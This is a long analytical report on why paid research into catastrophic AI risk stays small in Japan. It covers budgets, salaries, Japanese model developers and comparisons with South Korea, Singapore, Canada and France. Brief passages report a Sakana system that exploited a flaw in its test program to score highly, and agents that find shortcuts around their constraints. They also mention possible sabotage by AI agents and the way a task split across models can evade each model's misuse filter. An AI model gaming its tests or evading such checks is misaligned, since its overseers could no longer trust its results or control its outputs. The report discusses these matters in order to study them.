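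Koskinen's figures imply an exchange rate of about ¥157 to the dollar, which makes $2.1 million ¥330 million. The table compares this amount with some of the public budgets.

| Public budget | Amount | $2.1 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| J-AISI, fiscal 2024 supplementary budget | ¥380 million | 87% |
| Research centre on transparent and reliable AI, fiscal 2025 | ¥820 million | 40% |
| Expansion of J-AISI, fiscal 2025 supplementary budget | ¥8.8 billion | 3.8% |
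| All AI programmes, fiscal 2026 | ¥502.7 billion | 0.07% |

Koskinen appeals to donors partly on the grounds that researchers in Japan are cheap. The average mid-career salary there is ¥6.5 million ($40,000), or about $60,000 once taxes, insurance and other employer costs are included. Entry-level research jobs in AI safety abroad pay $80,000 to $110,000, which comes to $105,000 to $140,000 with American employer costs. On these figures, a researcher in Japan costs roughly half as much.

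The comparison could be wrong in either direction. It sets experienced people in Japan against beginners abroad, which understates how much cheaper Japan is. But ¥6.5 million is an average for all kinds of researchers, and someone who can publish on language models at ICML could ask a start-up for much more. J-AISI already finds that public-sector pay is too low to attract enough AI specialists. Some of the difference also comes from the weak yen, which could recover.

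The $2.1 million gap may be an underestimate. At $60,000 each, 41.5 more full-time jobs would cost about $2.5 million, before rent and computing. The $2.1 million would cover only about $51,000 per job, so some people would have to start partway through the year or accept less than the average.

With only $426,000, the groups could remove their worst organisational bottlenecks, but Koskinen thinks $1.5 million to $3.2 million would produce the best results. If the money fell short, two research grants would be cut first. A partly successful appeal might therefore pay for organisers and courses but barely increase the small number of salaried researchers.

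### Money, strategy or time?

Not everyone agrees that money is the main problem. The engineer working on J-AISI's evaluation environment thinks Japan lacks a strategy, and that it should choose a speciality that suits the country and is useful to the government. Singapore, for example, chose to specialise in testing AI products. Without such a choice, the engineer argued, more money wouldn't change anything. Rogers and the other organisers of AI Safety Tokyo had felt the lack of time more than the lack of money.

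Each person's work shapes how they see the problem. Koskinen wants to raise money for groups including AI Safety Tokyo. The engineer, whose company tests AI systems, recommends that Japan specialise in similar work. Most members of Rogers's group were busy professionals.

If $2.1 million arrived in 2027, Koskinen would expect most of the 44 jobs to be filled by the end of the year, mainly by people who now do the work unpaid. Filling the 35 research jobs would take more than half of the roughly 60 unpaid researchers on Koskinen's list. Some of them are students or already have good jobs, and some would hesitate to leave a secure job for a grant. If Rogers was right about time, many posts would stay empty or go to people who could spare only a day a week. Three-year grants would make that less likely.

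If the engineer is right, the jobs might fill quickly, but the new researchers would each follow their own interests, and neither J-AISI nor the ministries would use their findings. This claim is mostly about how useful the research would be. Even if it is entirely correct, a lack of money could still be why so few people have a salary to do the research.

The lack of a strategy may also partly explain the lack of money. Unclear plans were a common reason applications failed, and a foreign funder will want to know why research should happen in Tokyo when a group in Berkeley is already doing it. A good answer, such as access to J-AISI's test environment or to Japanese robot makers, would probably win more grants, but the people who could work out that answer are volunteers. Koskinen knows some people who would lobby J-AISI or the Cabinet Office for a salary, but nobody who would do it unpaid.

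J-AISI partly tests whether a lack of money is the obstacle, since it has already received funding. So far the money has led to more guides, tools and contracts, and plans for work on weapons, roughly what the ministries asked for. That supports the engineer's view that money does little without the right goals, and J-AISI's hiring problems support Rogers's view that the right people are hard to get. But most of the ¥8.8 billion became available only in 2026, and J-AISI can't offer market salaries. The independent groups already have people who want to study catastrophic risk, and they wouldn't have to follow civil-service pay rules. For them, a shortage of money is the most direct explanation, and funding a few three-year salaries would be a fairly cheap way to test it.

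## The missing frontier lab

AI companies, as well as governments and charities, pay for research on catastrophic AI risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety teams, so a researcher in San Francisco or London can get a job without applying for a grant or joining the civil service. Japan has no frontier lab. If this is why the field is so small there, more grants and courses will help only a little until a Japanese company catches up.

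### What a lab does for the people around it

The most obvious benefit of a frontier lab is jobs. Its safety team offers long contracts at market salaries, so an engineer with a mortgage can study deceptive models without the risk of depending on a one-year grant.

Lab employees can also use resources that outsiders rarely get, such as unreleased models, versions without safeguards, training records and a great deal of computing power. They can check when during training a model began to cheat on its tests, while most outsiders see only the finished model.

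Some employees then leave and start their own organizations. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley whose evaluation team later became METR, which independently tests frontier models. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI. Funders tend to trust these former employees more than volunteers they have never met.

A local lab may also make officials and journalists take the risk more seriously, because a minister can call in its chief executive and a newspaper can interview its staff.

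### What Japan has built

Several Japanese companies and public bodies train language models, but most of their models are small or specialise in Japanese. The National Institute of Informatics runs the public LLM-jp project, which released three models in September 2026 (春夏冬, 2026, *国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開 商用可のApache 2.0で8B・32B・33Bの3モデル ツール呼び出しに対応*). The largest has about 33 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Some Chinese models with downloadable weights had already passed a trillion parameters in 2025, though parameter counts are a crude guide to ability.

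NTT's tsuzumi 2, from October 2025, has about 30 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics processor (GPU). The start-up Preferred Networks trained a 100-billion-parameter version of its PLaMo model in 2024. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions published a research model with roughly 460 billion parameters the same year, but size alone didn't put a Japanese company at the frontier. SB Intuitions aims to be the best in Japan at Japanese, according to its *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択* (2026). Even that is hard, and the historian Christopher Harding wrote in Engelsberg Ideas' *Japan’s LLM language barrier* that no Japanese model came close to challenging ChatGPT inside Japan. One reason is that only 2% to 3% of the web is in Japanese.

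The most expensive attempt is Noetra, whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. The trade ministry chose the group for state support on 30 June 2026, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that the state will pay up to ¥1 trillion (about $6.2 billion) over five years, starting with ¥387.3 billion in fiscal 2026. That first-year sum is 44 times what J-AISI got for its expansion.

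Noetra plans to start with a reasoning model in fiscal 2026 and to have one that also handles images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). Its own computing centre, with about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs, should open in June 2028. Its main market is factories and robots. 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), which relays a Nikkei report, attributes that choice to the growing difficulty of catching up with American and Chinese companies in the most advanced models. Noetra could therefore meet its own goals without becoming a frontier lab.

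| Developer | Notable model | Compared with the frontier | Work closest to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI | Fugu Ultra | close in June 2026, using other companies' models | new security research group |
| Noetra | first one planned for fiscal 2026 | not aiming for the general frontier | none announced |
| SB Intuitions | Sarashina, about 460 billion parameters (2024) | far behind | predicting robot failures |
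| Preferred Networks | PLaMo, 100 billion parameters (2024) | far behind | platform for testing generative AI |
| NTT | tsuzumi 2, about 30 billion parameters (2025) | far behind | interpretability |
| LLM-jp | LLM-jp-4.1, about 33 billion parameters (2026) | far behind | data on risky requests |

None of the six seems to have a team working on catastrophic risk. None seems to have published a frontier safety framework either, which is a policy that names the dangerous abilities that would make a developer add safeguards or stop. Sony and NEC have published AI ethics principles, but these deal with matters such as privacy and fairness.

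### Sakana and self-improving AI

Sakana AI is the closest Japan has to a frontier lab. Kishima (2026) reports in *Japan's 'Sakana Fugu' multiagent AI scores well against Fable 5, GPT 5.5* that it was worth over $2.5 billion in June 2026, more than any other unlisted Japanese start-up. Its Fugu system is a language model trained to divide a task among other companies' models and check their output. The company reports in *Sakana Fugu* that the stronger version, Fugu Ultra, matches Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks. Fugu could not use either of those models, but it needed others from foreign labs.

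Sakana AI had chosen not to train large models from scratch. *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产* (杨, 2026) reports that its chief executive, David Ha, has called such models one of the fastest-depreciating assets in history. The company's Namazu Small model, released in November 2026, has 30 billion parameters and builds on an Nvidia model (Sakana AI, *Sakana Namazu Small*, 2026). Sakana's own tests compare it only with two other Nvidia models, so they don't show how far it is from the frontier. At a Tokyo symposium in October, the company announced that it would now train its own models from scratch (Sakana AI, 2026). The first, a small one, is due in spring 2027.

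Sakana has no frontier model, but it works on a subject central to catastrophic AI risk research. In June 2026 it set up a lab for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build better ones. heise's *AIs that program themselves* contrasts the launch with Anthropic's warning that such systems could develop faster than institutions can react, and that people could lose control.

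Sakana has seen small versions of the problem. In early 2025, one of its systems, meant to speed up GPU code, found a flaw in the testing program and used it to get high scores. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* lists agents that find shortcuts around their constraints among the failures the company has met, and calls such failures the central engineering problem of self-improvement. In it, the company promises to publish negative results and design verifiable safeguards from the start, but doesn't set a level of ability at which it would pause. None of the post titles on its website up to late November mentions a safety framework.

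Having a domestic lab doesn't necessarily make people more worried about AI risk. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber*, which announced a cybersecurity version of Fugu, complained of "fearmongering" about what frontier models can do. The company evidently sees some danger, since its staff review every application to use the product. But it also sells AI to banks and ministries, which gives it reasons to keep its customers calm.

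### Who signed in Seoul

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea held an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks.

None of the 16 was Japanese. Four more companies had joined by February 2025, again none of them from Japan. The signatories included Naver and Samsung from South Korea and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, none of which had a model at the frontier. A Japanese developer could therefore have signed too. (South Korea was a host and had an obvious reason to recruit its own companies.)

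Signing might have created a little work in Japan, because a signatory needs people to write a safety framework, test models against it and tell managers when a model fails. A company with small models would need perhaps one or two people for this, but even that would be a noticeable increase in a country with 2.5 paid jobs in the field.

### The foreign labs' Tokyo offices

OpenAI opened an office in Tokyo in April 2024, and Anthropic followed in October 2025. Anthropic says its chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Tokyo the week its office opened to meet the prime minister and customers and to sign the agreement with J-AISI.

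Both companies chose people with a business background to run their offices. OpenAI hired the former head of Amazon Web Services in Japan. Anthropic's head of Japan, Hidetoshi Tojo, had run the Japanese business of the data company Snowflake and led teams at Google Cloud and Microsoft. In Anthropic's announcement, Tojo said he looked forward to helping Japanese companies gain competitive advantages. The offices seem to be mainly for sales, customer support and government relations.

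Google is different because it has had AI researchers in Tokyo for years. None of the three companies appears to publish how many safety researchers it has there, so there may be a few that outsiders don't know about. But Koskinen's list contains no team at a foreign lab, and AI Safety Tokyo, whose members include Google staff, was still asking multinational companies for safety jobs in 2025. Much of a lab's safety work depends on daily contact with the people who train its models, so it is unlikely to be done in a sales office.

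Google's presence in Tokyo did lead to a new organisation, Sakana. Two of its founders, Ha and Llion Jones, had worked for Google there. They went on to build AI rather than study its dangers, which suggests that a lab's former staff help the safety field only if some of them had already worked on safety or cared about it.

### Why bother with Japan?

The lack of a lab may also affect where foreigners send money and people. The LessWrong commenter who asked in 2023 how much alignment in Japan mattered also wondered whether many people there were working on systems that could become AGI while ignoring existing alignment research. Another commenter wanted to know roughly how much Japan, Russia or China mattered before deciding where to send people.

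This reasoning makes sense for someone who wants to influence the companies that build the most capable systems. It is a much weaker reason not to fund research, because a method for detecting deception is equally useful whether someone invents it in Tokyo or Berkeley, and a researcher in Tokyo probably costs about half as much. A third commenter suggested that if Japanese academics were less hostile to alignment than Western ones, Americans might be more open to their ideas because the ideas came from another culture.

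It's hard to tell how much these low expectations have reduced funding. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the 2023 conference despite them. Most of the grant applications Koskinen knows of failed, but without the funders' reasons there is no way to tell whether the lack of a Japanese frontier lab counted against them.

The answer to the commenter's question would also be different now. Sakana is openly trying to build AI that improves itself, and the state is backing Noetra with up to ¥1 trillion. Neither is at the frontier, but a funder who wants to reach ambitious AI developers early would have a reason to look at Tokyo.

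### How much of the shortage could a lab explain?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute were studying catastrophic risk before DeepMind opened in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Worry about AI also helped create the labs. Jaan Tallinn, who spoke at the 2023 Tokyo conference, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and OpenAI's founders started it partly because they feared what other companies might do with the technology. Countries may therefore have both labs and safety researchers because the same people cared about advanced AI early on.

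Jobs inside frontier labs can't explain the whole gap either. If the labs employed half of the roughly 965 FTE outside government, and Japan had the same share of the rest as it has of AI research (1.7% to 3.1%), it would have 8 to 15 people, compared with its actual 2.5. For Japan to have only 2.5 at that share, the labs would have to employ 85% to 92% of the field, leaving 81 to 147 people elsewhere. That isn't plausible, because nearly half of the worldwide estimate is in policy, governance and advocacy, much of it at non-profits and universities.

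The less direct benefits are harder to measure, but Japan can get some of them from abroad. Foreign models have already alarmed Japanese officials. According to Sakana AI (2026), the government treats the growing number of software flaws found with AI's help as a national security issue, and regulators have asked top managers at financial institutions to get directly involved. J-AISI's contractor is preparing to test models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. But this concern is mostly about hacking and hasn't yet led to much work on loss of control.

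### Research with and without a lab

Work on theory or governance, such as Yamakawa's, doesn't require access to any model. For experiments, researchers can download open-weight models, whose learned parameters are public, and examine their internal activity. They can also train a model to deceive and then test whether their methods detect the deception.

LLM-jp is useful for this even though its models are weak, because the institute also publishes the data it used for post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. A researcher could change the data, repeat the stage and see how the model's behaviour changes. According to 春夏冬, post-training used about 35 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. For the smallest model, with 8.6 billion parameters, that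 gives

$$6 \times (8.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (35 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.8 \times 10^{21}$$

operations, if it was trained on all the tokens. A GPU that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 1,250 hours, which costs less than $4,000 at $3 an hour. The largest model would cost about four times as much. Reinforcement learning would add to this, because the model has to generate text as it trains, but a small grant could still pay for several such experiments.

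The results may not apply to much stronger systems. A model with 8.6 billion parameters may be unable to plan a deception that a frontier model could carry out, and a method that detects deception in the smaller model could miss it in the frontier model. Larger open-weight models reduce this problem, but they need far more computing power.

Some research still needs a frontier lab's cooperation, because only the lab's staff and outsiders it invites can study how dangerous behaviour develops while a model is in training, test a version without safeguards, or check whether the lab's AI agents might sabotage its research. Researchers elsewhere can pay to use released models, but may lose access at short notice. In June 2026, American export controls affected Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which Sakana AI cites as an argument for Fugu.

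When Fugu divides a task among models from several companies, each company's misuse filter may receive only a harmless-looking part of a harmful request. Researchers in Tokyo could study how often the filters miss such requests, and they would not need to train a frontier model to do so.

### Safety posts at Japanese developers

Japan's model programmes have created some safety jobs, though mostly in the broad sense of safety. The centre that builds LLM-jp also studies the transparency and reliability of generative AI, with funding from the education ministry. Preferred Networks is helping to build NICT's testing platform. SB Intuitions won state support in September 2026 for factory robots that predict when they are about to fail, so that a person can take over remotely.

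Sakana's new jobs are closer to catastrophic risk. In November 2026 it announced a Security Research Group, independent of its commercial business, to work on cyber defence and on the security and safety of AI itself. Sakana AI's *Member of Technical Staff (Security Research Group)* advertises full-time jobs in Tokyo for senior researchers with business English and conversational Japanese. They will turn vague worries, such as whether an AI agent is safe to deploy, into testable hypotheses, and help set the group's agenda. Most of the planned work is on ordinary software security. But a new employee who wanted to study how self-improving systems escape their constraints could probably make a case for it, and Sakana has such systems in-house.

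Noetra has much more money, but NEC doesn't mention a safety team in its announcement. Most of Noetra's researchers are on loan from its member companies, from the national institute AIST and from Preferred Networks. Many will presumably go back to their employers, so Noetra may produce fewer independent founders than an American lab.

A safety team at Noetra would cost little compared with the subsidy. At Koskinen's estimate of $60,000 a year per researcher, 0.1% of the maximum subsidy would pay for about 20 researchers for the full five years, enough to bring Japan into the expected range of 16 to 30. According to Chen, later payments already depend on Noetra's progress on its model, so the trade ministry could make a safety team another condition.

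## The same explanations tested on other countries

A condition that keeps research on catastrophic AI risk small in Japan should have some effect in other countries that share it. South Korea shares most of Japan's conditions, including difficulty with English, careers in large firms and AI developers that trail the frontier. Its government already pays teams of companies to build national AI models, and the Korea AI Safety Institute tests every team's model for performance and safety every six months. Singapore, Canada and France each share fewer of Japan's conditions.

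*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is the only count that covers all five countries. It lists no organisations in Japan, South Korea or Singapore, one in Canada and two in France. For comparison, we can predict the size of each country's field from its share of the world's AI articles, as we did earlier for Japan. We would then expect 30 FTE outside government in Japan, 25 in South Korea, 23 in Canada and 21 in France.

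### South Korea's six-monthly tests

In August 2025 the South Korean science ministry chose five groups, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and offered about ₩200 billion ($136 million) for chips, data and researchers. It planned to drop one group every six months until two remained (The Korea Times, 2025). A year later Upstage, SK Telecom and LG were still competing (Asia Business Daily, *Ministry of Science and ICT Selects Upstage, SK Telecom, and LG AI*, 2026). Lee expects the ministry to name the two finalists in February (*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, 2026).

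The ministry still sees a significant gap between these models and the global frontier (Money Today, 2026). It therefore plans a second project with ₩4.7 trillion ($3.5 billion) of public money, mostly for 10,000 Nvidia chips. The project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

The South Korean institute that tests the models opened in November 2024 with a mandate much like J-AISI's. Its first head, the information-security professor Kim Myuhng-joo, said the institute would help local AI companies reduce risks to their competitiveness rather than regulate them. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the 24 founding members of its consortium included Naver, Kakao and KAIST, a leading science university.

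But the Korean institute evaluates models itself, and cheaply. 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, reports that six people do the technical work. They test whether each model helps with hacking, gives out dangerous biological information or lets users get around its safeguards. The institute's 2026 budget is ₩8.9 billion (about $6.6 million), roughly a ninth of the sum the article gives for Japan. It has five GPU servers, two of them rented, and a lawmaker's office says this isn't enough to test trillion-parameter models properly.

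Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that the institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, all after their release. That is a lot for so few people, so most of the tests were probably routine. The science ministry told the newspaper that Japan, Singapore, Canada and France had published no evaluations of commercial models. The ministry has an interest in making South Korea look good, and it seems to undercount Britain's evaluations, since the same article describes a British report on an OpenAI model. But its statement about Japan fits the record of J-AISI, which has a much larger budget but hasn't yet published a test of a frontier model. In South Korea, the contest gives evaluators new models to test twice a year.

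Some of this work concerns catastrophe, mainly catastrophe caused by misuse. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Research* lists "research on future risks" as one of its tasks. The institute is also mapping AI risks with an American organisation, IST, which cites concern about people losing control of autonomous systems. However, Kim told MLex in late 2025 that the leading safety institutes were turning from hypothetical threats to malicious use.

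Much less activity is visible outside the institute. The American safety group FAR.AI reports that nearly 200 people attended its workshop in Seoul in July 2026 (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026), but many had probably flown in for ICML, which was held alongside it. One member of the programme committee, Kimin Lee, teaches at KAIST. Anthropic has offered up to 60 university researchers access to Claude for work on subjects including safety and alignment (Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity*). This lowers research costs but doesn't fund salaries.

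South Korea's science ministry plans to spend ₩27.4 billion on AI safety and trust in 2027, including work on deepfakes and ethics, and ₩6.149 trillion on AI performance and infrastructure. The second amount is 224 times the first, up from 36 times in 2024, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*.

South Korea shares most of Japan's other conditions. Koreans rank higher than Japanese people in EF's English ranking, but English is also very different from their own language. The big conglomerates recruit graduates and have traditionally paid by seniority, although many employees leave well before retirement age. Universities seem somewhat more open, since many more Korean students go abroad. In late 2023, the effective altruism group was a Discord server whose members were translating the movement's handbook (*State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem*). Beliefs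 are the main exception, because South Koreans were the most likely of nine nationalities to call extinction risk from AI a global priority.

### Why FAR.AI opened an office in Singapore

Singapore's English-speaking universities recruit worldwide, and many of its professionals work for multinational companies and change jobs fairly easily. Its government also spends heavily on AI research. MDDI's *Singapore invests over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* names responsible AI as a priority for new research centres. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University is Singapore's AI safety institute and has a S$50 million (about $39 million) grant from the National Research Foundation (Singapore AISI's *About us*).

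This has produced good research on AI safety in the broad sense. ETO counts 165 highly cited safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author in Singapore, compared with 99 for South Korea and at most 99 for Japan. Singapore has about six million people. But no Singaporean organisation appears in the 2025 count of the field, and in late 2023 the local effective altruism group had recently gone from having a full-time organiser to relying on volunteers.

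Singapore also brings foreign experts together. More than 100 experts from 11 countries worked on a list of research priorities in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, and an updated list followed in 2026. The Singaporean and Korean institutes spent six months testing whether AI agents leak private data, using 12 scenarios and two separate sets of software. Both found that an agent can complete a task perfectly and still leak sensitive information. This work is useful, but most of it isn't about catastrophic risk.

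FAR.AI opened its first office outside the United States in Singapore on 30 July 2026. One of its leaders, Adam Gleave, had run a workshop at the Tokyo conference the year before, so FAR.AI knew something about Japan. In *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026), chief growth officer Edward Yee credits relationships with two government agencies and the National University of Singapore. One agency is working with FAR.AI to test how chatbots persuade people, and the other had already worked with it on securing AI agents.

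The announcement doesn't give the number of staff or say whether Singapore is contributing money. The office may start with only a handful of people. Singapore's Economic Development Board, which tries to attract foreign companies, carried the announcement on its website, so the government evidently welcomed the office.

A second opening came that autumn. The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) planned a three-month fellowship from 21 September to 4 December, with loss of control among the research topics. *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open* offered housing, travel, up to $30,000 of computing per project and a stipend of S$5,000 (about $3,900) a month. The stipend is slightly more than an average mid-career researcher earns in Japan. The mentors came from Britain and China as well as Singapore.

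Singapore has no frontier lab of its own. OpenAI plans about 200 jobs there over the next few years, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to Open First Applied AI Lab Outside US in Singapore* (2026), but these are in a lab for applying AI. Singaporeans were among the strongest supporters of having independent experts test powerful AI, so the public isn't indifferent.

Singapore has worked in English for decades, yet paid catastrophic-risk research seems to have arrived there only recently. English probably made it easier for FAR.AI to move there, but it didn't create the field by itself. In *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, Koskinen argues that Japan could plausibly become Asia's largest AI safety hub. By late 2026 Singapore, unlike Tokyo, had an office of a well-known foreign safety group and a local organisation that could pay visiting researchers.

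### Canada and Yoshua Bengio

The Canadian organisation in the count is LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. It had about 10 people in 2025, a few months after Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, launched it in June. It started with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy also had some earlier contact with the field in Japan.

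LawZero works directly on loss of control. Iulian Serban presented its approach at the Seoul workshop. The group thinks current AI systems are dangerous because they pursue goals, and wants to build a "Scientist AI" that can reason and make predictions without trying to achieve anything. This AI would treat a false claim on Reddit as a fact about the person who posted it rather than about the world. Serban acknowledged that the design relies on the unproven assumption that intelligence can exist without goals.

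The count includes 10 people in Canada, all at LawZero, which is less than half of the 23 we would expect from Canada's share of AI articles. But it probably misses some people in Canada, because it still lists David Krueger's group of 15 under Cambridge, although Krueger moved to the University of Montreal in 2024. If all 15 worked in Montreal, Canada would have 25.

Canadian institutions helped before LawZero existed. In 2004 CIFAR, a research organisation that gets much of its money from the government, began backing Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and others who worked on neural networks when few people thought the subject promising. The academic-hiring explanation describes nearly the opposite in Japan. Canada's government safety institute has C$50 million over five years, and CIFAR uses part of that to fund outside researchers, which J-AISI doesn't do.

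Canada has a strong model developer, Cohere, but no frontier lab. Canadians made up 4.8% of the respondents to *EA Survey 2024*, and in the Public First poll they were among the most negative about AI's effect on society. Canadian engineers can change employers mid-career without giving up much seniority pay. Most Canadians speak English, although LawZero is in a mainly French-speaking city.

### How France built a field outside its universities

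France is a better test of whether rigid universities keep the research small. Before applying for most permanent junior lecturer posts, a candidate needs approval from a national council divided by discipline. The council can therefore reject someone whose research falls between two disciplines before any university considers them.

Yet the count lists 19 people at two French non-profits, nearly the 21 expected. SaferAI, with 14, studies how to assess and manage AI risks, and CeSIA, with 5, campaigns and teaches. Students at elite French colleges founded EffiSciences, an association that ran intensive courses in AI safety, and some of its leaders went on to start the two organisations. Both rely largely on grants and donations.

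A young person in France could therefore take a course on catastrophic AI risk, meet others interested in it and find a job without persuading a hiring committee. Japan now has similar courses, but hardly any organisations that can employ their graduates.

The French example does less to explain technical research, because both non-profits appear in the count's policy, governance and advocacy list. Such work needs less equipment and fewer specialists than experiments on language models do. The staff numbers are also guesses, but even if they were twice the real figures, France would still have about 10 people, four times as many as Japan.

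France shares some of Japan's other conditions in milder forms. French people have to learn English, but English and French have a lot in common. Permanent contracts strongly protect employees, which makes some reluctant to leave, but staying at one company matters less for pay than in Japan. Effective altruism has a presence in France, and many of the French respondents to the survey were students. Mistral AI in Paris is closer to the frontier than any Japanese developer but behind the leading American labs. French people were among the most negative about AI's effect on society.

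### The five countries side by side

In the table, "yes" means the country has the obstacle named at the top of the column. Field size is the number of paid staff outside government, with the expected number in brackets.

| Country | Hard to work in English | Rigid academic hiring | Careers tied to one large firm | Few effective altruists or rationalists | No frontier lab | Low public concern | Little money for independent groups | Field size |
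|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | 2.5 (30) |
| South Korea | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | no | probably | none listed (25) |
| Singapore | no | no | no | partly | yes | no | less since 2026 | none listed in 2025; at least one office since |
| Canada | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no | 10 (23) |
| France | partly | yes | partly | partly | nearly | no | no | 19 (21) |

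The Japanese figure comes from Koskinen's local survey and the others from a worldwide web search. A similar survey in Seoul might well find a few paid people there too.

If a country has an obstacle and still has a sizeable field, that obstacle doesn't keep a field small on its own. Removing it wouldn't be enough to make a field grow if a country without it has a small field.

The lack of a frontier lab looks like a weak explanation here, because Canada has no such lab and France has at most something close to one. China has developers near the frontier, but the count lists only about 45 people at five Chinese groups, compared with the roughly 240 that China's share of AI articles would predict. The count probably misses many Chinese researchers, but it provides no evidence that having such developers is enough to produce a proportionate field.

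Rigid academic hiring isn't enough to explain a small field either, as France shows. It may still determine where the work happens. Takahashi noticed in 2024 that many of the new safety organisations in the United States, Britain and Canada were independent non-profits. These can hire whom they like, so a country with inflexible universities can still do the research outside them if someone funds it.

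Low public concern explains little. South Korea and Germany were at opposite ends of the poll on extinction risk, but neither has a large listed organisation. However, the poll wouldn't show whether AI researchers in South Korea were much less worried than the public.

The table's evidence on English is mixed. Singapore had a small field despite speaking English, so better English wouldn't be enough in Japan. The French case suggests that a moderate language barrier isn't decisive. But we can't learn from either country what happens when English is as hard as it is for most Japanese people and the other conditions are favourable.

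The effective altruism explanation fits better, since no country in the table has a large field but few effective altruists. Canada is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because Bengio came to the subject as an academic, although donors close to the movement helped pay for LawZero. Germany shows that a large movement isn't enough to produce a large field. It had 7.0% of the survey's respondents, more than any country except the United States and Britain. Based on its share of AI articles, it should have about 35 people in the field, yet no German organisation has ten or more people in the count. Some Germans may have gone to work in London or California instead.

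The money explanation fits every row, partly because we count only paid staff, and somebody must be paying them. It is more useful to ask why the money arrived. In Canada donors backed a famous scientist, in France they backed organisations that grew out of a student movement, and in Singapore public agencies had built relationships with a foreign non-profit. None of these has happened yet in Japan, though it has a group of experienced volunteers.

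### What only Japan and South Korea share

Only Japan and South Korea combine serious difficulty with English, careers tied to large firms and few effective altruists. The field is small in both countries, so any one of the three could be the cause, or all of them together. To separate these explanations, we would need a country where people struggle with English but change jobs easily, or one where effective altruism is strong although few people speak English well. Adding more European countries to the comparison wouldn't help much.

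China comes closest to the first description, since job changes are common in its technology industry. It has about a fifth of the expected number of people, compared with about a twelfth in Japan. That would fit the idea that lifetime employment does some harm in addition to the language barrier. But China also has much stronger AI companies and a very different government, and the difference between the two fractions is small given how rough the counts are.

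A weak effective altruism movement and a lack of money are just as hard to separate as explanations, because the movement's donors are among the field's main funders. Singapore's active government and its use of English are also hard to separate, because FAR.AI could take advantage of both.

The table can rule out the claim that one obstacle is decisive everywhere, but it can't measure how much each obstacle contributes in Japan. Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and the table has only five countries, with several entries marked "partly".

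### One scientist can change a country's total

Without LawZero, Canada's listed field would be zero, the same as South Korea's. The best evidence that a country doesn't need a frontier lab would then come from France, though Mistral arguably counts as one. So one person's decision affects what the table seems to show.

Bengio had spent decades building a large AI institute in Montreal before he turned to catastrophic risk in 2023. He could recruit staff, attract donors and get ministers to listen, and he later chaired an international scientific report on AI safety. Few people anywhere could have done the same. Hinton, who lives in Toronto, also began warning about AI that year, so Canada had two of the best-known scientists on the subject.

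A famous supporter isn't essential, however. Yann LeCun, the French scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Students and recent graduates still did most of the work of building France's two organisations.

Support from respected academics isn't always enough either. Takahashi and Yamakawa hold senior posts and have argued for years that Japan should take these risks seriously, but ALIGN still has almost no money for salaries. They are much less famous than Bengio, and foreign donors may never have heard of them. A scientist in Japan with Bengio's standing could probably raise enough for a team of ten, four times the number of people now paid to work in the field outside J-AISI.
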